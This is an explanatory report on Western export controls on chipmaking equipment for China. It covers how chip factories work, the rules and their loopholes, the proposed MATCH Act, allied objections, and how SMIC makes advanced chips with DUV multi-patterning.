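# Denying China chipmaking equipment: how much it slows Chinese chip production, and for how long

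## How advanced chips are made and what a delay would mean

Chipmaking equipment prints, etches, deposits, cleans and inspects the layers of a computer chip. Companies in the United States, the Netherlands and Japan build most of the advanced machines. The three governments now block or limit sales of many of these machines to China, along with some of the parts, software and expertise that keep them running. The first big step came in 2019, when the Trump administration persuaded the Dutch government to block sales of the most advanced printing machines. The United States issued much wider rules on 7 October 2022, and Japan and the Netherlands announced their own in March 2023. The restrictions are meant to leave China with fewer and worse chips for artificial intelligence (AI) and for its armed forces. Analysts disagree about how far they have succeeded and how many years the effect can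 last, and much of the disagreement is about how a chip factory works.

### From bare wafer to finished chip

A factory starts with a wafer, a disc of polished silicon usually 300 mm across, and builds many copies of the same chip on it at once. It makes the transistors (tiny switches) at the bottom, then adds layers of metal wiring on top to connect them. Each layer requires roughly the same sequence of steps.

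A deposition machine first lays a thin film over the whole wafer, sometimes a single layer of atoms at a time. Another machine covers the film with photoresist, a light-sensitive coating. In the next step, lithography, a scanner projects a pattern onto the resist, one patch of the wafer after another, and a chemical developer washes part of the resist away to leave a stencil. An etching machine cuts into the film through the gaps in the stencil, usually with electrically charged gas. Cleaning machines remove the spent resist and any stray particles, since a speck too small to see can ruin a transistor. Inspection machines look for defects and check that the lines are the right width and that the new layer lines up with the old one. Then a deposition machine adds the next film. At various points other machines heat the wafer, polish it flat or fire ions into it to change how it conducts.

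An advanced chip needs hundreds of these steps, done on dozens of kinds of machine, according to IAPS's *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, a briefing from a think tank that favours the restrictions. The factory then cuts the wafer into individual chips, called dies, and the ones that work go on to packaging.

Errors compound over a sequence this long. If a chip takes 500 steps and each step spoils one die in 10,000, the share of dies that survive, called the yield, is about 95%. If each step spoils one in 1,000, the yield falls to about 61%, and at one in 200 it is only 8%. Real defects are less evenly spread, but this compounding is why a machine slightly less precise than the best can be much less useful in a factory. It is also why news that a Chinese company has built a machine for some step is weaker evidence of progress than it seems.

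It also matters that the steps run in series. A factory's monthly output cannot exceed what its scarcest type of machine allows:

capacity = the lowest figure, over all machine types, for (number of machines × wafer passes each completes per month ÷ passes each wafer needs)

A factory with ten scanners, each able to complete 100,000 passes a month, can process 25,000 wafers a month if the chip needs 40 passes, however many etching machines it has. If the factory lacks a machine for an essential step and has no substitute, it can't make the chip at all. More often there is an imperfect substitute. An older scanner, for example, may produce the same pattern by printing a layer in several steps (multi-patterning). If that raises the count from 40 passes to 60, the same ten scanners can process only about 16,700 wafers a month. A missing machine can therefore stop a production line or only reduce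 its output, and much of the argument over the restrictions is about which has happened.

Delays in getting equipment affect new factories first. SMIC is China's largest foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. In February 2023 it warned that trouble getting key equipment might postpone mass production at a $7.6 billion plant by one or two quarters, according to *Balancing the Ledger*, an early assessment by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. IAPS estimates that equipment makes up 70–80% of the $10–20 billion cost of a new factory, with single machines costing from $5–10 million to nearly $400 million.

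### Logic and memory, mature and advanced

Logic chips, such as the processors in phones and AI chips, perform calculations. Memory chips hold data. The two main types are DRAM, which holds the data a processor is working on and loses it when the power goes off, and NAND flash, which keeps data without power. An AI chip needs both a logic processor and fast memory close by, in the form of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked DRAM. Logic and memory production depend on different machines. Advanced logic depends above all on fine lithography, while NAND makers increase capacity mainly by adding layers, which relies on deposition and etching. A ban on one type of machine can therefore severely limit a logic factory while barely affecting a flash factory.

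The chip industry calls each generation of manufacturing technology a process node and gives it a name such as "28 nm" or "7 nm". The numbers once described a real dimension but are now only labels, with smaller numbers for newer, denser technology. Companies usually call 28 nm and everything older "mature", while US rules treat logic chips at about 16 nm and below as advanced. Roughly two-thirds of chips still use technology that came to market before 2005, according to a figure put to the engineer Rakesh Kumar in an interview, *The Endless Chip War* (Kumar, 2026). Kumar adds that some aerospace and military equipment may never move to newer chips because the old ones withstand harsh conditions better.

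China has been adding capacity for mature chips very fast. By the US government's count in late 2022, it accounted for nearly 75% of the world's new capacity for certain mature chips since 2020. Headlines about record Chinese chip output are therefore usually about chips that the restrictions were never designed to stop.

### The companies

ASML, a Dutch company, dominates lithography and is the only seller of EUV scanners, which print with extreme ultraviolet light. China has never received one. The best scanners China can buy are immersion DUV machines, an older type that shines deep ultraviolet light through water, and Nikon, of Japan, is ASML's only established rival in making them. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA are all Californian. Applied Materials has the widest range of any toolmaker, including deposition, etching and polishing machines. Lam Research concentrates on etching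 and deposition and sells heavily to memory makers, while KLA leads in inspection and measurement. Tokyo Electron makes the machines that coat and develop photoresist, and also competes in etching, deposition and cleaning.

TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry, makes most of the world's advanced logic chips, including Nvidia's, and is the benchmark for what chipmaking equipment can do. When people say China is a certain number of years behind, they generally mean behind TSMC.

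SMIC is the nearest Chinese equivalent. Huawei, best known for phones and telecoms equipment, designs China's leading AI chips and has relied on SMIC to make them. In 2019 the United States put Huawei on its Entity List of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. CXMT is the main Chinese maker of DRAM, and YMTC is the main maker of NAND flash. Hua Hong is a foundry that works chiefly at mature nodes. All of these companies relied on imported machines as they grew. As late as 2021, Chinese suppliers provided less than 8% of the country's chipmaking equipment, according to CSIS figures.

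### What the restrictions are for

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the press release announcing the October 2022 rules, describes their target as China's ability to buy and make "certain high-end chips used in military applications". Sullivan (2022) had described a broader aim three weeks earlier in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*. He dropped what he called the "sliding scale", under which the United States needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead, and said it must now keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory.

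CSIS's *China’s New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War* contrasts the new controls with earlier ones, which let China advance, but more slowly, and depended mostly on who the buyer was and whether the use was military. The new controls covered the whole country and were meant to push Chinese factories below the level they had already reached. The Biden administration also planned to keep the performance thresholds fixed instead of raising them every few years, so that the gap would widen as other countries advanced.

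Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, whose department wrote the rules, said in a speech at MIT that November that they targeted the chips that train large AI models and run advanced military and surveillance systems, and the machines that make those chips (*Remarks by U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo on the U.S. Competitiveness*). Right after the speech, Foreign Affairs asked her whether the controls should also cover less advanced chips (*Taming China's Tech Power*, 2022). She said this was "quite explicitly not our strategy" because China could make such chips itself or buy them elsewhere. She wanted to keep the lead in advanced chips "as long as possible".

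The closest thing to an estimate of that period is a remark by Raimondo, which CSIS quotes in fragments: "It's a grand vision," and then "five or six years . . . we will have achieved a lot of that." CSIS presents this as the time frame for limiting China's access to advanced chips and tools. Counted from October 2022, it ends between late 2027 and late 2028. The remark is a weak basis for a deadline, because Raimondo was also running a $52 billion programme of subsidies for American chip factories, and her "grand vision" sounds at least as much like building plants at home as like holding China back.

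By the end of her term, US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had lost confidence in export controls. "Trying to hold China back is a fool's errand," she told the Wall Street Journal in December 2024. *Raimondo* (Ward and Fitch, 2024) reports her view that the subsidies matter more than the controls, which she called "speed bumps" (quoted in van Gerven, 2025, *US Commerce Secretary*).

### Tactical gain and lasting lead

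Delaying China's chip production temporarily can still be worthwhile. A tactical gain temporarily reduces the quantity or quality of the chips China can make. A lasting lead is a gap that remains after China has had time to adapt, by building its own machines or finding another route. Sullivan's language and the fixed thresholds suggest that the aim is a lasting lead. A temporary delay, even one of five or six years, is a tactical gain.

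The effect of a temporary delay depends on how fast output would otherwise have grown. If China's production of AI chips would have doubled every year, a one-year delay leaves it with half as many chips at any given date, and a two-year delay with a quarter. If production would have grown by 20% a year, a one-year delay leaves it with about 17% fewer. AI chips are a fast-moving industry, so a delay that would be trivial in a slower one can be severe.

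The chips China goes without during those years are a real loss to it, but whether the United States benefits depends on what it does in the meantime. RealClearWorld's *The Limits of U.S. Export Controls on China* (2025), an opinion piece, argues that the controls must both slow China significantly and give the United States time to strengthen its own position, and that current policy fails on both counts. The second condition is a sound test of American strategy, but it needs separate evidence from the first, because the United States could fail to build factories in Arizona even if the controls kept SMIC from getting the machines it wanted.

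Cold War history supports both sides. Kumar credits the denial of chip technology with crippling the Soviet Union's precision weapons and economy, and even says it cost the Soviets the Cold War. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a scholarly article on CoCom, the Western export-control body of that era, argues that the Soviets obtained key technologies anyway, and that the list of controlled goods kept growing until enforcement weakened and allies began to defect. The two accounts are partly compatible, because a country can obtain individual machines and still fail to build an industry that makes good chips in bulk. The article's warning that controls weaken over time applies far more to keeping a lasting lead than to making a tactical gain.

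### Four quantities to judge

"Are the restrictions working?" has no single answer because it runs together four quantities that can move in different directions.

News coverage focuses on the most advanced node China can reach. One chip in one phone is enough to establish that node, so we can infer almost nothing from it about how many such chips a factory can make.

For AI, the key measure is production volume, because a large system uses tens of thousands of chips. A factory's output depends on the number of wafers it processes, the number of dies on each wafer and the yield. IAPS estimated China's 2026 production of AI chips at only 1–2% of US companies' production.

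The cost per working chip is the cost of processing a wafer divided by the number of good dies on it. If a wafer costs $10,000 to process and holds 60 large dies, each good die costs about $280 at a 60% yield. If the yield is 30% and the extra steps raise the wafer cost to $15,000, each good die costs about $830. The Chinese state can pay that difference, and CSIS stresses that Chinese chipmakers with heavy state support do not have to show a profit each quarter as American ones do. But the subsidy cannot recover the machine time spent on dies that failed, so where scanners are scarce, low yield does more harm by reducing the number of working chips than by raising the cost of each one.

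The last measure of delay is the time until the restriction stops mattering, when China's output of advanced chips would hardly increase even if it could freely buy every banned machine. Because the manufacturing steps run in series, that date depends on the machine that is hardest to replace. According to IAPS, ASML needed 17 years and €6 billion of research to bring EUV to market. China could take more or less time, because it already knows that EUV is possible and can hire people who have worked on it, but has no access to many of ASML's suppliers.

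Each of the four needs a comparison with what would have happened without the restrictions, a step people often skip. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7 nm chip made by SMIC, about five years after TSMC had reached that node. Fortune (2024) reported that Raimondo cited the lag as a success for the controls. But SMIC was already years behind TSMC before October 2022. The restrictions' effect is only the part of the gap they added, and the phone alone cannot show how large that part is. The 1–2% figure has the same weakness, because US companies have their chips made largely by TSMC and an unrestricted China would still have started well behind.

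The comparison matters just as much for claims that the restrictions backfired by driving China to build its own machines, because China was already trying to do so long before they were imposed. In April 2018 the United States cut off ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company that had broken sanctions on Iran, and brought it close to bankruptcy within months. According to CSIS, China then published an official series on 35 technological "chokepoints" and in 2019 added $35 billion to a national chip fund that had begun with $21 billion, while companies stockpiled machines well beyond their needs. A senior US official told CSIS that, on a scale of one to ten, China's effort to shed foreign technology "was already an eleven" before October 2022.

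If so, the restrictions have not made China less dependent on foreign equipment than it would otherwise have been, which is a convenient conclusion for a US official to reach. China's earlier investment suggests that they had some effect. CSIS found in its early assessment that China's national chip funds had put only about 4% of their semiconductor investment into equipment makers, perhaps because officials assumed that foreign machines would stay available. The restrictions therefore probably added to the push for Chinese-built tools, and denying China some of its output now probably means that the constraint will end sooner.

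## Which machines China can and cannot buy

A Chinese factory's chance of getting a machine depends on the machine, who will use it and for what, which government has authority over the sale, and how its officials handle licence applications. News reports often mention only the machine. The Netherlands restricts immersion DUV scanners, for example, but ASML still sells some in China because the Dutch government licenses older models for factories that make mature chips.

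### How to read an export rule

A countrywide control covers sales of a given type of machine to any buyer in China. An Entity List control covers sales of any goods to a named organisation. An end-use control depends on what the buyer will do with the goods. Since October 2022, for example, an American company has needed a licence to send even an ordinary pump to a Chinese factory that it knows makes advanced chips. The three controls overlap, and a seller needs a licence if any one of them applies.

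The Netherlands and Japan mostly control goods leaving their own territory. The United States also controls foreign-made goods if controlled American parts exceed a set share of their value, normally 25% for sales to China. A €60 million Dutch machine with €6 million of such parts, or 10%, falls below the usual threshold. But if the US Commerce Department sets the threshold at zero, a single controlled part brings the machine under American rules. The foreign direct product rule extends American controls to goods that companies make abroad with American technology. Nearly every chipmaking machine contains electronics that depend on American design software or factory equipment, so the rule could in principle cover nearly all of them.

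Whether China can buy a machine that needs an export licence depends on how US officials review the application. Under a "policy of denial" they refuse, under a "presumption of denial" they refuse unless the applicant can show a strong reason not to, and under "case-by-case review" they may well approve. Commerce put SMIC on the Entity List in December 2020, but applied a presumption of denial only to items "uniquely required" for chips at 10 nm and below. Few machines fit that description, since a deposition machine that works at 7 nm usually works at 28 nm too. Officials reviewed everything else case by case. According to figures that House Republicans released in 2021, Commerce approved 188 licences, worth nearly $42 billion, for SMIC's suppliers between November 2020 and April 2021. Suppliers don't ship everything a licence allows, but SMIC could still buy most of what it wanted once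 they had done the paperwork.

### How the rules grew

The first refusal concerned an EUV scanner that SMIC ordered from ASML in 2018. ASML needed a Dutch licence to export it because EUV was already on the control list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which some 40 countries coordinate exports of arms and sensitive technology. The Dutch government blocked the sale in mid-2019 by not renewing the licence when it lapsed. China has no EUV scanners because of that decision, which a later Dutch government could in theory reverse, since no Dutch law bans EUV sales to China by name.

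The American rules of October 2022 required a licence to ship a short list of machines, mostly for deposition, to any Chinese buyer. They also introduced the end-use control, which covered factories making logic chips at 16 or 14 nm and below, DRAM at 18 nm and below, or NAND flash with at least 128 layers. Commerce applied a presumption of denial to licence applications for Chinese-owned factories and reviewed those for foreign-owned ones, such as the Korean memory plants in China, case by case. A separate provision limited the work American citizens and residents could do for advanced Chinese factories.

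In October 2023, the US Commerce Department expanded its list of restricted machines and extended its controls to two of ASML's older immersion scanners, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. Any American content in these scanners now made them subject to US rules if they were going to an advanced Chinese factory. The Dutch government did not yet restrict these scanners, so the US was in effect doing it instead.

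Japan began requiring export licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment in July 2023. The Netherlands followed in September with controls on ASML's newer immersion scanners, the NXT:2000i onwards, and some deposition machines. Neither government named China. Japan's rule applies to most of the world, with easier terms for a group of trusted countries, so its effect on China depends on how officials handle each application. ASML kept shipping newer scanners to China under existing licences until the Dutch government revoked some of those licences from January 2024. In September 2024 the Netherlands took over licensing of the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i from the United States, and in April 2025 it added some measuring and inspection equipment to its controls. Japan also extended its list in 2024 to equipment including electron microscopes for examining chips.

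The United States issued its last big package of export controls in December 2024. The Commerce Department added 140 organisations to the Entity List, including Chinese toolmakers and chip factories, and controlled another 24 types of equipment. It also wrote a foreign direct product rule for chipmaking equipment, which could have covered sales by ASML and Tokyo Electron, but it exempted exports from 33 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan. The rule therefore applied mainly to machines from places such as Malaysia, Singapore and South Korea.

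The biggest change of 2025 was the affiliates rule, which was in force for six weeks. On 29 September, Commerce extended Entity List restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed organisations, even if the company itself was not on the list. On 10 November, after a trade truce between Presidents Trump and Xi, Commerce suspended the rule for a year. The rule was due to return on 10 November 2026 unless Commerce extended the suspension, so anyone judging the position in December 2026 would need to check for an extension.

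The United States has not substantively updated its list of controlled machines since December 2024. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* says the same of US equipment controls as a whole, but this omits the affiliates rule and Commerce's decision in August 2025 to end the standing permissions that let Samsung and SK Hynix supply their Chinese plants with American equipment. The two companies now depend on annual approvals.

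The table shows which machines a Chinese-owned factory can and cannot buy under these rules, and what would change under the MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, as introduced in April 2026.

| Machine | Present position | Under the MATCH Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| EUV scanners | Never available | No change |
| Newer immersion DUV scanners (ASML NXT:2000i onwards) | Dutch licence needed; in practice unavailable since early 2024 | Ban for the whole country |
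| Older immersion DUV scanners (NXT:1970i and 1980i) | Dutch licence needed; available to many mature-node factories | Ban for the whole country |
| "Dry" DUV and older scanners, which print coarser patterns | Available to most unlisted buyers | Still available, but not to SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, CXMT, YMTC or advanced factories |
| Most advanced deposition, etching and inspection machines | US licence needed, usually refused; Dutch and Japanese rules cover fewer types | Same limits for all three countries |
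| Ordinary machines for mature nodes | Available to most unlisted buyers | Still available, but not to the same five companies or advanced factories |

### Where the gaps are

Chinese companies can sometimes avoid controls on a named buyer by purchasing through another firm. Commerce did not list Swaysure, Si'En Qingdao and Pensun, three chip companies that it linked to Huawei, until December 2024, five years after it listed Huawei. By then the three had already bought equipment. Before the listing, a toolmaker could sell them any machine outside the countrywide controls, provided it did not know that they would use the machine to make advanced chips. In September 2025 Commerce listed two more firms, GMC and Jicun, which it accused of acquiring American equipment for SMIC.

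The affiliates rule closes only part of this gap, because it covers just the companies that a listed organisation owns. If a city investment fund owns both a listed foundry and an unlisted one, the rule does not apply to the unlisted foundry, because the listed one does not own it. The rule also does not apply to a company in which listed firms hold 49%.

Many machines sold for making mature chips can also make advanced ones. SMIC made the 7 nm chip in Huawei's 2023 phone with the kind of immersion DUV scanner that foundries worldwide use for 28 nm chips. A licence can restrict a machine to mature production, but American officials need the Chinese government's agreement to inspect a factory in China, and a company can move a machine to another building.

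Parts are harder to control than whole machines. The laser in an ASML DUV scanner usually comes from Cymer, which ASML owns, or Gigaphoton, a Japanese company. If a government refuses to license the scanner, another supplier may still be able to sell the laser, either as a spare or for a scanner that a Chinese company is trying to build. American rules have covered some parts for Chinese toolmakers since 2022, but allied rules have focused on finished machines.

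Japan's rules took effect more than nine months after the American rules of October 2022, and the Dutch rules nearly eleven months after. The Netherlands did not require its own licences for the older immersion scanners until September 2024. Chinese chipmakers used these delays to stock up. The allied rules also remain narrower than the American ones. ChinaTalk reports that ASML and Tokyo Electron are still allowed to service machines in Chinese factories known to make advanced chips, which American toolmakers are barred from doing.

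Two factories under the same roof, or two suppliers selling the same kind of machine, can fall under different rules. It is safe to say that China "cannot buy" a machine only if a control covers the whole country, every supplying country has a matching policy, and regulators routinely refuse licences. EUV scanners meet all three conditions and the newest immersion scanners come close, but most other equipment in a chip factory does not meet them.

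### What the MATCH Act would do

The sponsors of the MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware) designed it to address two of these gaps. The press release *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, 2026) says that front companies and subsidiaries get around controls on named buyers, and that allied toolmakers sell what American ones cannot.

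The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) came first, on 2 April. Ricketts and three other senators introduced a companion bill, the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), on 13 April. Both bills combine a countrywide ban on certain machines with a much wider ban on supplying certain factories.

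The countrywide ban would cover every immersion DUV scanner, including the older models that the Netherlands now licenses. It would also cover machines that etch and fill the vertical connections in high-bandwidth memory, machines that etch at very low temperatures (which flash makers use for deep holes), and machines that deposit cobalt (used in wiring). Officials would also have to list any other equipment that China and the other "countries of concern", such as Russia and Iran, cannot make in quantity at a quality comparable to the market leader's. The ban would exempt existing foreign-owned factories in China, such as Samsung's, but not future ones.

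The wider ban would stop suppliers from sending almost anything, including old machines and spare parts, to factories belonging to SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei or Hua Hong. Both bills also cover each named company's subsidiaries, its joint-venture partners and firms under common ownership or control with it, which would guard against purchases through sister companies. The same restrictions would apply to Chinese toolmakers, closing much of the gap in the controls on parts.

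Allies would have 150 days to adopt equivalent rules. After that, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their exports, either directly or by restricting the parts their machines need. A single waiver could extend the deadline by up to 90 days. If the president signed these terms on 31 December 2026, the deadline would fall on 30 May 2027, or 28 August with the full waiver. Chinese buyers would have five to eight months' notice and could use it to stockpile. Both bills would require officials who seek the waiver to report what they have done to prevent this.

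Both bills have a very wide legal reach because they reduce the American-content threshold to zero and also count a foreign-made product as subject to US rules if it contains a chip that American technology presumably helped to make. ChinaTalk considers the language too vague to settle whether Cymer and Gigaphoton could keep supplying lasers for scanners in China. Under the wording of the April bills, continued supply seems unlikely for the named companies, since a modern laser has chips in its control electronics. The main uncertainty is enforcement, where ChinaTalk expects the administration to do the bare minimum.

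### How the versions differ

The House and Senate bills differ in how long the controls would last and how firmly they would apply, although ChinaTalk calls the bills identical in substance. Most importantly, the House bill expires five years after enactment, while the Senate bill has no end date. A permanent law fits the aim of a lasting lead better than a five-year one, which suits a tactical gain.

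The bills also set different conditions for overriding an ally. The House version requires Commerce to act unless officials certify that all the supplying countries have adopted the controls. The Senate version treats each country separately and requires officials to certify that diplomacy has failed and that further delay would materially harm American national security. An administration that wanted to spare the Netherlands could do so more easily under the Senate text, which also calls for "positive incentives" to win allies over.

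The Senate bill defines more precisely when a Chinese machine counts as an adequate substitute. Suppliers in China and other countries of concern must be able to meet 75% of those countries' current demand, and advanced chipmakers elsewhere must be as willing to use their machine as the market leader's. If those suppliers made an excellent etching machine but could meet only 60% of demand, foreign etchers of that kind could still go on the list. The House bill requires production "in high volume" and leaves officials to decide what that means. But it is stricter about companies that disguise their ties to a factory. It covers any factory that a named company has ever owned, or that manufactures at its direction, so selling a factory to a friendly investor would not exempt it.

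Congress may vote on a text that differs from both April versions. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the House bill on 22 April by 36 votes to 8, according to a bill-tracking page, wtfvote.us' *MATCH Act*. The committee approved an amended substitute, which replaces the original bill's entire text. Negotiators for the two chambers then attached the act to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Any provision that a commentator quotes from April, including the five-year limit and the 150-day deadline, could have changed since.

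As of 9 December 2026, the MATCH Act was not law. On the morning of 8 December, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, thought the proposal was too broad and might slip to the following year. The negotiated defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), was released that evening. It includes the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chip exports, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), an AI-written Swedish digest that relies on the South China Morning Post and other outlets. According to the digest, the defence bill was due to go to the House Rules Committee on 9 December and then to both chambers. The Associated Press reported on 9 December that a vote could come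 within the week, in ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026).

### The allies' objections

The Dutch government objects mainly to the principle of American control over Dutch exports. In an interview with Politico, a foreign ministry spokesperson called such measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The European Union's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, has said that allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation, not impose them on each other. Neither argument depends on whether the ban would slow Chinese chipmaking.

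Dutch Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the act "extremely ill-advised" and said existing rules and agreements make it unnecessary. His case is good for EUV and the newest immersion scanners, which the Netherlands already keeps out of China. It is much weaker for older immersion scanners, where the Netherlands requires a licence but many sales still go ahead. Whether existing rules are enough depends on whether those sales feed advanced production, and SMIC's 7 nm chips suggest that some have.

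ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that limiting sales would push Chinese rivals to build their own machines faster, though ASML has an obvious interest in saying so. Politico put China's share of ASML's 2025 revenue at nearly a third, while IO+ gives about a fifth without naming a period. The research firm Morningstar estimated that the act could threaten €5–7 billion of sales in China, or 15–21% of ASML's 2025 total of €32.7 billion. But Morningstar also thought ASML could redirect most of that demand to other customers, which weakens the commercial objection, at least while factories elsewhere are waiting for scanners.

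The sponsors reply that American companies have already given up these sales and that allied companies have taken them. Ricketts's office says the bill puts diplomacy first and applies American controls only to countries that miss the deadline. In the same release, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an outside supporter of the bill, points out that chipmaking equipment is the Netherlands' largest export to China, Japan's second largest and America's third. The size of this trade helps explain why years of talks have not produced identical rules, but it also shows how much Washington is asking of its allies.

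In *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026), House Foreign Affairs Committee chairman Brian Mast says that without these machines, China cannot make its own chips and probably won't be able to "for years to come". That overstates what a sales ban can do, because Chinese factories would keep the scanners they already own.

ChinaTalk compares the bill to the Reagan administration's attempt in 1982 to stop European companies from working on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments ordered their companies to continue, and Reagan withdrew the sanctions within months. The comparison is imperfect, as ChinaTalk recognises, because Washington has been negotiating with the Dutch and Japanese for years, and both have tacitly accepted the foreign direct product rule as a way to stop smuggling through other countries. But the heaviest penalty, cutting ASML off from American technology, would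 be awkward to impose because Intel's and TSMC's factories in the United States also depend on ASML's scanners.

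## What can be made without EUV machines

Without EUV, Chinese factories depend on immersion DUV scanners, which the MATCH Act would ban. *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank that wants tighter controls, puts the number of these scanners in Chinese factories at several hundred. SMIC has used such machines to make 7 nm chips, on sale since 2022, and a denser successor, on sale since late 2025. The wavelength of the scanners' light is too long to print the finest lines in those chips directly, so SMIC forms the lines in stages, each of which takes machine time and spoils some chips.

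### What one exposure can print

Engineers measure the fineness of a pattern by its pitch, which is the width of one line plus the gap beside it. The finest pitch a scanner can print follows from Rayleigh's law, which Colburn, Dai and colleagues, in *22nm-node logic lithography at the boundary of the resolution limit*, express in terms of half the pitch:

half-pitch = k1 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

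Numerical aperture measures how much light the lens can collect. The factor k1 covers everything else about the process, including the photoresist and the angle of the light. Engineers work hard to lower k1, but ASML puts its physical limit at 0.25.

An immersion scanner uses 193 nm light and has a numerical aperture of 1.35. The wavelength divided by the aperture is 143 nm, and the smallest possible half-pitch is a quarter of that, about 36 nm, for a pitch of about 71 nm. Factories can't quite work at this limit. ASML's product page *TWINSCAN NXT:2000i* gives a production resolution of 38 or 40 nm, depending on how the scanner lights the pattern. That means a pitch of 76 to 80 nm and a k1 (the half-pitch as a fraction of 143 nm) of 0.27 or 0.28. The scanner in ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Fi*, from the older family that the Netherlands still licenses for many Chinese factories, also resolves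 38 nm, as fine as the newer model.

An EUV scanner uses 13.5 nm light, and the standard version has a numerical aperture of 0.33. The same calculation gives a theoretical minimum half-pitch of about 10 nm. In practice, the minimum is 13 nm (a pitch of 26 nm), according to Semiconductor Engineering, so one EUV exposure can print lines about three times closer together than one immersion exposure can.

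### Dividing the pitch

The obvious way to get below a 76 nm pitch is to print every second line, then print the ones in between. The factory exposes the first set of lines and etches it into a hard film. It then coats the wafer with fresh resist, exposes the second set through a different mask (the plate that carries the pattern) and etches again. This method, called litho-etch-litho-etch, can halve the pitch, but the industry site SemiWiki points out that the two sets of lines are not guaranteed to align correctly. A product notice, *EUV Lithography System* (2015), gives the alignment error of ASML's NXT:1980Di as 1.2 nm if the wafer stays on the same holder and 2 nm if it moves between machines. ASML quotes 2.5 nm for the NXT:2000i on real products. If the lines and gaps should all be 20 nm wide, a 2.5 nm error makes one gap 22.5 nm and the next 17.5 nm.

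Self-aligned double patterning avoids this problem because it needs only one exposure for the lines:

1. The scanner prints lines at twice the final pitch, and an etching machine turns them into ridges in a temporary film.
2. A deposition machine covers the ridges and the floor between them with a thin, even film.
3. An etching machine cuts straight down. This clears the film from the floor and the tops of the ridges but leaves it on their sides.
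4. Another etch removes the ridges, leaving two thin walls where each one stood. The walls have half the pitch of the original lines.
5. A final etch uses the walls as a stencil to cut the pattern into the layer beneath.

For quadruple patterning, the factory etches the pattern of the walls into a second temporary film to make a new set of ridges, then repeats steps 2 to 5. Despite the name, the scanner still prints the lines only once. Deposition and etching machines do most of the extra work, which is one reason American restrictions on those machines matter even for a country with enough scanners.

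The wafer has to go back to the scanner afterwards, because this method produces only long parallel lines and a circuit needs short, separate wires. SemiWiki describes a preferred way of cutting the lines that takes two more masks, since neighbouring lines need different etches, and those masks may themselves need double patterning. An EUV scanner can simplify this step. According to Silicon Semiconductor's *Imec pushes the limits of EUV lithography single exposure*, the Belgian research centre imec showed metal lines at a 32 nm pitch in 2017, using immersion quadruple patterning for the lines and EUV for the breaks between them. SMIC has to use immersion for both the lines and the breaks.

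The table gives a simplified count for one layer. It leaves out the etching that goes with the cuts.

| Method | Finest pitch with immersion DUV | Exposures | Deposition and etching | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single exposure | 76–80 nm | 1 | 1 etch | Focus and dose of light |
| Litho-etch-litho-etch | 38–40 nm | 2 | 2 or 3 etches | Misalignment of the two sets of lines |
| Self-aligned double patterning | 38–40 nm | 1, plus 1 or more for cuts | 1 extra film, 4 etches | Uneven film thickness; misplaced cuts |
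| Self-aligned quadruple patterning | 19–20 nm | 1, plus often 2 or more for cuts | 2 extra films, 7 etches | The same errors, built up over two rounds |

The 19–20 nm pitch in the last row is a calculated figure that a factory would struggle to reach. The industry's roadmap, ITRS (2015), listed immersion quadruple patterning as an option down to a pitch of 22 nm (a half-pitch of 11 nm).

SMIC's newest process, N+3, is well inside that range. STEEL, the teardown laboratory of the research firm SemiAnalysis, cut up a Huawei Kirin 9030 phone chip and measured it under an electron microscope. *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?* (STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) reports a pitch of 32.5 nm in the lowest layer of wiring. Double patterning can't produce pitches below about 38 nm, so this layer needs quadruple patterning, and its line widths repeat in a way consistent with that.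 The next two layers have pitches of 38 and 40 nm, which double patterning can just achieve.

The scanner has to print the lowest layer at a pitch of 130 nm (4 × 32.5), which is easy, and the next two at 76 and 80 nm, which is right at its limit. Those two layers can't shrink further unless SMIC moves them to quadruple patterning too. Many of the other layers don't need multiple patterning, since the wiring from the fifth layer up has a pitch of 80 nm or more.

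The difficulty with the lowest layer comes after the exposure. Its ordinary wires are 21.5 to 24 nm wide, so the gaps between them are about 10 nm. A cut misplaced by 2.5 nm is off by a quarter of the distance to the next wire.

Estimates of how much this slows a factory down vary. The American Enterprise Institute counts more than 80 lithography steps in a modern 7 nm chip, with about a dozen of the most critical layers needing double or quadruple patterning. It estimates that Chinese factories use one and a half to two times as many scanner hours per wafer as TSMC does with EUV. *China AI & Semiconductors Rise* (Patel, Ahmad and Xie, 2023), an earlier SemiAnalysis report, puts SMIC's 7 nm process at just over 60 lithography layers, about 40 of them critical. The gap between a dozen and 40 is partly a matter of definition, because a layer can need a good scanner without needing multi-patterning.

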